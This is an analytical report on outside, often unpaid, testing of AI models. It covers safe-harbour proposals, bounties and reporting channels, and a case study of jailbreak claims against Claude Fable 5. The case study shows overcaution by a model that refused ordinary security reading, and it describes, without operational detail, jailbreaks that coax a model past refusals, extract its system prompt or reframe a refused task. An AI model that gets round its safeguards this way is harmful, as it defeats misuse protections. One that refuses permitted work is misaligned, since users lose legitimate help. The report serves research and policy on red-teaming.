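Many people test AI models without a contract, a fee or the chance of a prize. Some publish jailbreaks as a hobby, as several people claimed to have done with Claude Fable 5. "Unpaid" here means only that the developer pays no wage or reward. A university or newspaper may still pay the tester's salary, and donors support evaluators that decline developers' fees, such as METR.

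| Tester | What the developer provides | Who chooses what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Academic or journalist | Nothing beyond the released model | The tester |
| Hobbyist who publishes jailbreaks | Nothing beyond the released model | The tester |
| Volunteer recruited by a company | Early access | The tester, within the company's rules |
| Researcher with free credits | Use of released models, usually worth up to $1,000 | The tester proposes and the company selects |

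Academics, journalists and hobbyists don't need a company's approval to choose a question or publish the answer, though their work may break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists some of what outside researchers have found in released models, including flaws involving languages with little training data, jailbreaks that rely on ordinary persuasion, and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the company's fine-tuning service without detection.

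### Why people work for nothing

Most survey evidence on motives concerns bounty hunters, who put money ahead of learning and enjoyment in Akgul and colleagues' survey. People who test without pay presumably care more about learning and enjoyment.

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) draws on 28 in-depth interviews with people who deliberately got language models to produce content they weren't supposed to. The interviewees had a wide range of jobs. The activity took off in late 2022, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. Hardly anyone was offering pay for it then, so pay can't explain much of the early interest.

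Academics need publications, and a new kind of flaw in a famous model makes a good paper. Concern for the public also motivates researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues say researchers prefer to test systems with millions of users because flaws there pose immediate risks. A well-known jailbreak can also lead to work for a hobbyist, since companies such as Gray Swan recruit people who have shown they can break models.

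These motives probably affect what people look for. A hobbyist may get more attention for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear than for finding a slight but widespread bias against older job applicants. An academic has more reason to measure the bias, but may take a year to publish the result.

### Free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic give safety researchers free credits for their APIs, which let programs send requests to a model. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

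| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, more in rare cases |
| Who may apply | People at universities, research organisations and nonprofits that do research | Researchers in AI safety and alignment; no affiliation rule stated |
| Models | Publicly available ones | The standard public ones |
| Review | Every three months | First Monday of each month |
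| Exemption from the usage policy | None | None |

Anthropic limits its credits to safety and alignment topics it considers a high priority. It receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't reply to those it turns down. OpenAI's topics are broader and include fairness, effects on society and possible misuse. OpenAI says it especially wants to support people with limited money and institutional backing.

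Neither programme exempts researchers from the usage policy, even if they study jailbreaks. OpenAI invites proposals on red-teaming methods, but a researcher who loses an account for this work can only appeal afterwards. Anthropic applies its normal enforcement once an account's rate of violations passes a threshold, so even a careful jailbreak study could trigger it by running enough tests.

Jailbreak researchers can either apply to Anthropic's paid bounty, which restricts what they may publish, or ask for an exemption if they already work closely with an Anthropic employee. Researchers without such contacts may be more independent, but they have less chance of an exemption. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had already described a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped them get into its programmes.

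OpenAI and Anthropic give more to scientists who use their models for other research. In July 2026, OpenAI began a programme to give 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, as part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reports credits of up to $20,000 for selected scientists, at least 20 times the usual safety grant. The companies may expect a new drug to benefit the public more than another bias study would, but a new drug is also better publicity for them.

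### The Sora protest

In 2024, OpenAI gave several hundred artists early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator. On 26 November, some of them put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with it. The tool sent requests to OpenAI's servers using the artists' access, rather than running a copy of the model.

PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) reports that the artists who leaked Sora told OpenAI in an open letter that artists were not its "unpaid R&D". They complained that hundreds of people were finding errors and giving feedback to a company worth $150 billion without fair compensation, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). A few of those people would have their films shown through a competition. The artists also objected that OpenAI wanted to approve every video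 before anyone posted it. They weren't against AI art, but said the programme had become more about publicity than about creative work and criticism.

OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. It required artists only to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, also quotes the company as saying that the artists had helped it prioritise new features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting them through grants, events and other programmes.

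OpenAI shut down the tool the same day and suspended Sora for all early users, including those not involved in the protest. More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024).

OpenAI had a fair point about pay. Adults can reasonably choose to trade feedback for early access to a tool, and many artists would have enjoyed it. But OpenAI didn't address the approval rule in its reply. If an artist found that Sora showed every surgeon as a man, OpenAI could stop the artist from posting the video that showed this, and paying the artists wouldn't have changed that. A better rule would have let testers publish criticism after a short delay, with exceptions for dangerous material and trade secrets.

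### Terms of service and account bans

People who test released models don't need approval to post their results, but a company could close their accounts or even sue them for the testing. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the work that safety researchers do, such as jailbreaking.

Companies enforced their rules unevenly. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but they knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

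A researcher who is banned can lose far more than the subscription fee. In a hypothetical case, losing an account would set a doctoral student's other work back by 200 hours. If a safety test carries a 10% risk of a ban, the expected delay is 20 hours, on top of the time spent on the test.

Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. In the United States, a company might sue someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for accessing a model without authorisation, or under copyright law for getting around technical protections. In 2022, the Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But in CyberScoop's article *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The policy also applies only to criminal charges,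 so a company can still sue.

The risk seems to influence what people study. In informal discussions, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues heard of researchers who chose milder topics, such as text instead of offensive images, or shared their results only with close contacts. Many also tested Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without an account to lose. These reports come from people who did safety research anyway, so they probably understate how many others the rules deter.

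### The safe harbour proposals

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, offer an appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to avoid harming users, respect privacy, report flaws promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. More than 350 people signed a letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

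The proposal also says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise, it could withdraw protection from researchers whose findings embarrassed it.

The main objection is that criminals could pretend to be researchers. The answer to this is fairly convincing for the legal promise, because a court can examine afterwards whether someone reported the flaw and followed the rules. The objection is harder to answer for the technical promise, because a company that leaves an account open might discover that someone was lying only after they had extracted instructions for a biological weapon.

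Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That seems right for the most dangerous topics. But a false claim to be a researcher would do little harm in tests of bias or flattery, so vetting there would mostly add delay, and a quick appeal would be enough.

A 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, took up the same problem. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists it among the recommendations behind the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that the platform launched in January 2026. A company that adopts the statement agrees to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service, not to sue the researcher, and to speak up for them if somebody else does. The statement covers unintended model behaviour as well as security flaws.

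HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for security research to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne (2026) did not name any AI developer that had adopted the AI version when announcing it.

| Promise | Does it cover jailbreak research? | Does it protect accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Yes | Yes, with an appeal |
| HackerOne's AI statement | Yes, at companies that adopt it | Not explicitly, though it lifts conflicting terms |
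| OpenAI's bounty policy, July 2024 version | Yes, if the research follows the policy | No clear promise; banned researchers can appeal |
| Anthropic's security policy, May 2026 | No | No |

OpenAI widened its promise after it saw an early draft of the 2024 proposal. In the July 2024 version, OpenAI offered safe harbour for research on model behaviour, but said it would pay for such work only in very limited cases. OpenAI may have changed the wording since. Anthropic's promise not to sue comes with its security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, so someone who emails in a jailbreak can't be sure the promise applies.

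In Piao and colleagues' study, most vendor policies that mention AI contain some legal safe harbour, but very few put jailbreaks in scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) repeats the call for protection against both lawsuits and suspensions, and points out that companies can promise this by contract without a new law. Anthropic and OpenAI could make that promise now, at least for topics where a mistake wouldn't endanger anyone.

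### Where to send a report

An unpaid tester with a serious finding also has to work out where to send it. Anthropic gives one email address for jailbreaks in its bounty policy and another in its Transparency Hub. If a flaw affects Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the tester may have to fill in three different forms.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. There was also little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

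FLARE-AI, published in June 2026, is an open-source form meant to replace much of this work. A report moves through it roughly as follows:

1. The tester answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the tester to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.
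3. Otherwise, the first two answers determine what the form asks next. Six fields are compulsory, and a tester who wants to give more detail can fill in up to about 30.
4. The tester names the affected models, and the form shows the relevant company policies and suggests recipients.
5. The form produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. The tester can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once.

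FLARE-AI's most useful feature is sending one report to several developers. Gray Swan's contests showed that an attack on one company's model can also work on other companies' models. Those companies might never see the attack, but a hobbyist who found it could use FLARE-AI to tell all of them in a few minutes.

There is still little evidence that the form works. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in summer 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. They found ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, which the team fixed. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

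Easier reporting could also bring in even more bad reports. Automated submissions have already led Google to restrict one of its bounties, and a form that reaches dozens of organisations at once could send the same bad report to all of them. FLARE-AI offers no reward, which helps limit spam, but some people would still send worthless reports for attention. Recipients will probably need a shared way to filter them. The form also gives testers no safe harbour, so they still have to trust each company that receives their report.

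### Flaws that no bounty covers

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether AI models treat the companies that made them more leniently, a flaw that a company would be unlikely to advertise a reward for finding. The experiment covered 21 models from seven companies, 206 negative news stories and 25 ways of asking about them. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other models did. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

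In one example, a model advised the user, "Don't make this an OpenAI scandal". One such answer is weak evidence of bias, because the advice might be sensible. Researchers can see the bias only by comparing many models' responses to the same story. If they ran every combination, they needed 108,150 answers. A bounty that pays for a single reproducible failure is poorly suited to this kind of evidence.

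The experiment doesn't show whether the companies trained their models to do this, whether they let it happen by accident, or whether the models developed the preference on their own. Each would need a different remedy, and an outsider can't tell them apart without access to the training records.

Companies may also prefer not to hear about some flaws. The artist Reid Southen and the researcher Gary Marcus tested Midjourney and reported in 2024 that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost testers hundreds of dollars in lost subscription fees. Rewarding the two men would have meant paying for evidence that copyright holders could use in court, so it seems very unlikely that any company would offer such a reward without outside pressure.

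Ordinary users can find serious flaws too. In 2020, many Twitter users complained that the site's automatic cropping of pictures seemed to favour white faces. They had no special access and mostly posted examples. Twitter investigated and partly withdrew the tool. In 2021 it made the tool the subject of the first bias bounty, but the users who had raised the problem received nothing.

### What happened when companies paid for bias

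Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties up to November 2024 and found five programmes, all run by American organisations.

| Organiser | First run | What participants tested | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Its own image-cropping model | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit | 2022 | A dataset made for the contest | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | An open-source language model | $24,000 |
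| Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit | 2024 | Datasets, in three contests | About $10,000 per contest |
| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Its customers' systems, in private | Depends on the bias |

The published prizes total about $77,000, less than OpenAI's maximum base award for a single security flaw. Twitter was the only company on the list to open its own product to the public, and it had already partly withdrawn that product. Twitter has not held another public bias bounty.

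Twitter got useful results for its $7,000 in prizes. Entrants reported many biases beyond race and gender, and some had no background in machine learning. The winners included a doctoral student, a start-up and a human rights researcher. Small prizes can evidently attract a varied group of people to a well-defined problem, at least when the problem is already famous.

The scoring was more questionable. Twitter gave more points to harms that affected more people, and Kenway and colleagues objected that this discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Suppose, hypothetically, that one flaw slightly misrepresents ten million people and another leads to serious harassment of 20,000. A contest that multiplies severity by the number of people affected could easily rank the slight misrepresentation first. Twitter also didn't publish the winners' scores, so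 outsiders couldn't check how much this weighting affected the results.

Contests can also exclude the people most likely to notice a bias. Twitter required code as well as a written explanation, and the Department of Defense admitted only people based in the United States. Kucenko and colleagues describe a welfare-fraud algorithm in Rotterdam that wrongly singled out young single mothers who spoke little Dutch, some of whom lost part of their benefits. Few of these mothers could have submitted working code, but they could have described what was happening to them. Kucenko and colleagues therefore want organisers to lower the technical requirements. Organisers could pair affected people with programmers, or accept a clear written account and measure the bias themselves.

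### Who can afford to work unpaid

Unpaid testing is much easier for people who have a salary and some control over their time. A professor can make it part of the job and a software engineer can do it in the evenings, but a freelance artist who spends a week testing Sora loses a week's income.

Free credits cover only a small part of the cost of this testing. At a hypothetical price of one cent per answer, 108,150 answers would cost about $1,080, slightly more than a typical credit grant. Two months of a researcher's time at $50 an hour would cost $16,000, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's credits cover. OpenAI also requires an affiliation, so its preference for people with few resources doesn't help someone without an institution.

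This probably gives a skewed picture of what goes wrong, because testers at American and European universities tend to notice failures in the languages and situations they know. A nurse in Lagos who sees a chatbot give bad advice in Yoruba may have a more important finding but lack a grant, a contact at the company and the time to run a proper study.

Modest stipends for people's time would help more than larger credits. For $250,000, a foundation or government could pay 50 people $5,000 each, choosing them partly for what they know about a language, an illness or a kind of work. If developers paid, they would need to give up control over who gets the money and what recipients publish, or they would soon have the same argument that OpenAI had with the artists.

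## Claude Fable 5, tested by paid, partnered and unpaid outsiders

In June 2026, bounty hunters, security firms, a government institute, a hobbyist and researchers at a partner company looked for weaknesses in the same Anthropic model. Anthropic released it in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend important software.

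| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models and reports that an external bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |
| By 11 June | Pliny the Liberator, a hobbyist known for jailbreaks, claims publicly to have "liberated" Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government, aware of a report by Amazon researchers, puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
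| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

### Who tested the model, and for what reward

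| Testers | Reward | Access | What they reported | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunters | Money for qualifying jailbreaks | Fable's safeguards, before launch | Two jailbreaks, each limited to a particular task | Anthropic |
| Security firms | Presumably a fee | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | One exploit of a browser flaw | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | None from Anthropic; a public body | The final version of Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single requests and partial progress on longer attacks | Anthropic |
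| Pliny the Liberator | Attention; no known payment | The released product | Answers on several sensitive subjects | The public, on X |
| Amazon researchers | Their salaries; no known bounty | Fable 5, Mythos and Opus | Several software flaws and one demonstration of an exploit | The report reached Anthropic and the government |
| 0DIN | Business for its bounty and scanner | The released product, for a few days | Eleven known jailbreaks that worked | The public, on its blog |

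Most details of the pre-launch tests come from SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, which summarises Anthropic's own safety report. The main bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, which worked only on fairly simple tasks that also have legitimate uses. A second, private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of which contained a jailbreak.

The firms had narrower assignments. 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to create ransomware and failed. Trajectory Labs worked for five days, built its own software for the attack and got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Both used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic says Trajectory Labs tested an earlier version of the safeguards. Another partner, which Anthropic hasn't named, tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on the launch version, and none of the harmful requests it made in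 a single message succeeded.

AISI got further in less time. Within a few hours, it got Fable 5 to answer single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it also got the model to use tools over several steps for a malicious purpose, but not to complete a long attack. AISI called these results interim and warned against comparing Fable's safeguards with other models' based on these times.

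Amazon belonged to Project Glasswing and offered Claude to its own cloud customers, so it had reasons both to find weaknesses in the model and to want it back on sale. Unlike hobbyists, its researchers could also compare Fable with Mythos. Anthropic hasn't said who gave the researchers' report to the government.

### What the 1,000 hours ruled out

The 3/*T* limit from Anthropic's earlier bounties also applies to this one. Over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, it gives

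*3 ÷ 1,000 hours = 0.003 per hour, or one per 333 hours*

With 95% confidence, testers like those in the bounty would find universal jailbreaks no more often than that. This limit is approximate because the 1,000 hours are an estimate.

Again, the average doesn't show how much testers differ in skill. Bounty hunters found one task-specific jailbreak per 500 hours, while AISI needed a few hours to find one that seems to have covered more. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that testers, including its own teams and the US government, spent thousands of hours in total before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That is better evidence than the bounty alone, though Anthropic didn't give an exact figure or say how much of the time was spent testing the final version.

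A launch also exposes a model to far more testing than any bounty. Suppose the true rate were a tenth of the limit, or one universal jailbreak per 3,333 hours. If 10,000 people each spent an hour on the model in its first week, they would find three on average, with a 95% chance of finding at least one. A confirmed universal jailbreak on the second day would have been embarrassing for Anthropic but consistent with the bounty result.

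Nobody confirmed a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined in a footnote to its launch post as a prompt, script or harness that lets someone use the model as if its safeguards weren't there. Amazon's researchers reported one kind of behaviour, and 0DIN reported a count of techniques without saying how much each could do. Pliny's claim came closest because it covered several subjects, but Anthropic disputed that the answers were dangerous.

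Anthropic knew at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible. Outsiders had found some, and Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again when the safeguards blocked it. The tasks were mostly simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the launch, describes breaking the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

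### Pliny's claim

Pliny posted screenshots and the supposed text of Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of the safety systems. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. But the classifiers, which provide the main protection against the worst misuse, run separately and would still have been working.

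Anthropic also said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable. This is plausible, because when a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8. The other answers contained only general information that was already public, and a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content.

Part of this dispute is about what "jailbreak" means. Training a model to refuse is a safeguard too, so getting past the refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answer is harmless. Anthropic's spokesperson used a narrower definition, which also required meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By 30 June, Anthropic was using the broader definition. It called the jailbreaks of Fable reported so far "minor", meaning that they unlocked only things its classifiers block as a precaution.

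Anthropic probably had the better case on the more important question of danger, but outsiders can't check it properly. Screenshots don't show which model wrote an answer or whether an expert would find it useful, and only Anthropic has the logs. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) examined the same problem more carefully. It used an automated toolkit to attack Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and every apparent success got a second, independent judgement.

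### The Amazon report

Far fewer people have seen the Amazon report. Anthropic sent it privately to Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's bounty, and asked for her opinion. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, an article on the website of Luta Security, the company she runs, suggests that she was the only outside expert who had read it.

According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers made an ordinary defensive request. They then did several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris concluded that this wasn't a bypass of the safeguards, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and check the fix.

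Anthropic gives a less benign description of the same output, saying that Fable identified a number of flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a script may test a repair by attempting the attack, which would succeed on an unrepaired system.

Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models to find out whether the report revealed anything special about Fable. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers hadn't unlocked any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

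This is good evidence about the flaws in the report, but leaves open what the same approach would do with harder ones. The difficulty is clearest in the four categories into which Anthropic sorts cyber requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
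| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing repairs | Allow |

Finding a flaw can belong in the second or third category, depending on whether other models could find it too. But a user may make the same request in both cases, and a classifier can't easily tell in advance how hard the flaw will be to find. If a defensive request gets Fable to find simple flaws in simple code, it might also get Fable to find flaws in complex code that no other public model would notice. Tests on known and planted flaws can't show whether it would. Anthropic could find out by applying the Amazon researchers' method to flaws that only Mythos 5 has found, but it hasn't described such a test.

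Moussouris also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first claim was wrong, since Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. But Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Moussouris was right that blocking the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders.

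Fable was already blocking some harmless requests before the new classifier. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher who found that Fable refused even to read a blog post if it had anything to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic had deliberately made its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, larger than for any earlier model.

### Why the government stepped in

The government's side is harder to assess because its letter, which Anthropic received on 12 June, gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic says officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It objected that a general rule of recalling products over such findings would stop almost every new release by leading developers.

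Some caution was understandable. Mythos-class models were better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws, and AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Officials who heard that a large technology company had got past the safeguards couldn't know right away how much the method would let an attacker do. Testing weaker models takes time, and an attacker could have acted in the meantime.

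But the controls fit this concern poorly. They also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat and was available only to vetted partners. Defenders lost both models, while attackers could still use other companies' models to find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

It was also unclear what would satisfy the government. According to a news report Willison quoted, one option was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though this might be impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the answer might instead be a change of attitude, so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy". A developer could not use either standard to decide when to withdraw a model.

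In the same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, proved mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Governments therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks matter, because a rule that allowed none would keep every model off the market.

The controls ended after Anthropic worked with officials and Amazon on the new classifier. Anthropic says CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier and wider access to future models.

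### The eleven jailbreaks that 0DIN already had

Hall reports that the eleven jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release, without any new research. 0DIN called eleven a minimum because the shutdown interrupted its testing, and it expected the number to rise once Fable returned. It doesn't seem to have published a newer count.

On 16 June, Hall blamed the shutdown on Pliny's viral post. Two weeks later, Anthropic published an account in which it named the Amazon report instead. Anthropic's account is more convincing because the company had dealt directly with both Amazon and the government.

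Hall doesn't say what each of the eleven jailbreaks got the model to do, or whether it defeated the classifiers or only the model's own refusals. Readers therefore can't judge from the count how serious the jailbreaks were. Eleven that produced only textbook information would matter less than one that produced a new attack on a bank.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula for scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 10. A quarter of the score depends on the share of tested vendors whose models are vulnerable, and another 15% on the share of tested models that are vulnerable. The remaining 60% depends on how well the technique works across subjects and how dangerous its outputs are. A technique that works on every model tested earns four points from the first two measures. One that works on the models of only one vendor out of five earns half a point for vendors instead of two and a half.

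This suits 0DIN's customers, who may use models from several companies and want to know which techniques threaten all of them. But it doesn't show whether a Fable jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, which was the government's question.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's answer to that question is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The published version is an early draft. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

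| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

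The first two axes measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real trouble. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise with language models, so a jailbreak could be very hard to operate but still produce work that impresses a professional hacker.

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied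 from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

The calculated level is a floor. Anthropic can raise it but can't lower it, and gives three main reasons for doing so:

- The jailbreak has produced something serious enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- Anthropic has no quick way to reduce the risk.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another unresolved one.

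This rule is sensible for a scale that a developer applies to its own product. Anthropic has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor, and the floor stops it from lowering a score after the calculation. Anthropic can still choose a low score on an individual axis, and capability gain leaves the most room for judgement.

### How Log4Shell falls to level 0

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in logging software that a huge number of other programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find Log4Shell, first at that time and then today.

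| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Can other tools find the flaw? | No, by assumption | Yes, every scanner detects it |
| Capability gain | Large | Zero |
| Other three axes | Added to the score | Ignored |
| Result | A more severe level | CJS-0 |

The model's output is the same in both columns. In 2021, it would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems before anyone could repair them, but today a free scanner would give them the same information. Even if the 2021 technique could find only this one flaw, and so scored zero for breadth, Anthropic could raise the level because the flaw affected so many systems.

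By the same reasoning, the Amazon report would probably be CJS-0, because weaker models could reproduce everything in it. Anthropic made this argument during the dispute and then turned it into the first step of a general standard. The argument may well be right, but outsiders have some reason to be wary of a test that a company wrote shortly after the event and would pass.

A jailbreak's level on the scale can also fall over time without Anthropic repairing anything. In early June, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release Mythos-class models with fewer protections within six to twelve months, according to SC Media. Once they do, many jailbreaks of Fable will fall to level 0. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, since an attacker would use the less protected model, but a falling average level wouldn't show that Fable's safeguards had improved.

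### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, calls the four axes a reasonable start but warns against repeating past mistakes with CVSS. For years, many organisations used the CVSS score alone to decide which flaws to fix, although it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on the score.

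The CJS scale similarly covers little about where the model is running. A jailbreak that may make a customer-service chatbot give bad advice could let an agent with access to a company's main systems shut them down. Anthropic can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to assess that part themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't bother, as happened with CVSS.

The newsletter also argues that an independent body should own the scale, because software companies that grade their own flaws face questions about their credibility. It favours OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader score for AI flaws. The newsletter's writer discloses being a founding member of that project. Independent ownership would help most with disputes over capability gain, because a neutral group could test the weaker models itself instead of relying on the developer's results.

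### The cyber jailbreak programme

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned. It also promised that a team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic will start to deploy protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that criminals are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks.

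El lado del mal, a Spanish security blog, calls the programme a bug bounty and welcomes it as a sign that companies now take jailbreaks seriously. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have published reward amounts or results for it, though its standing biology bounty offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. Without a reward figure, a professional can't judge whether a week on Fable would pay better than a week on Google's products. The programme may therefore appeal mostly to people who already have a jailbreak or who want the credit.

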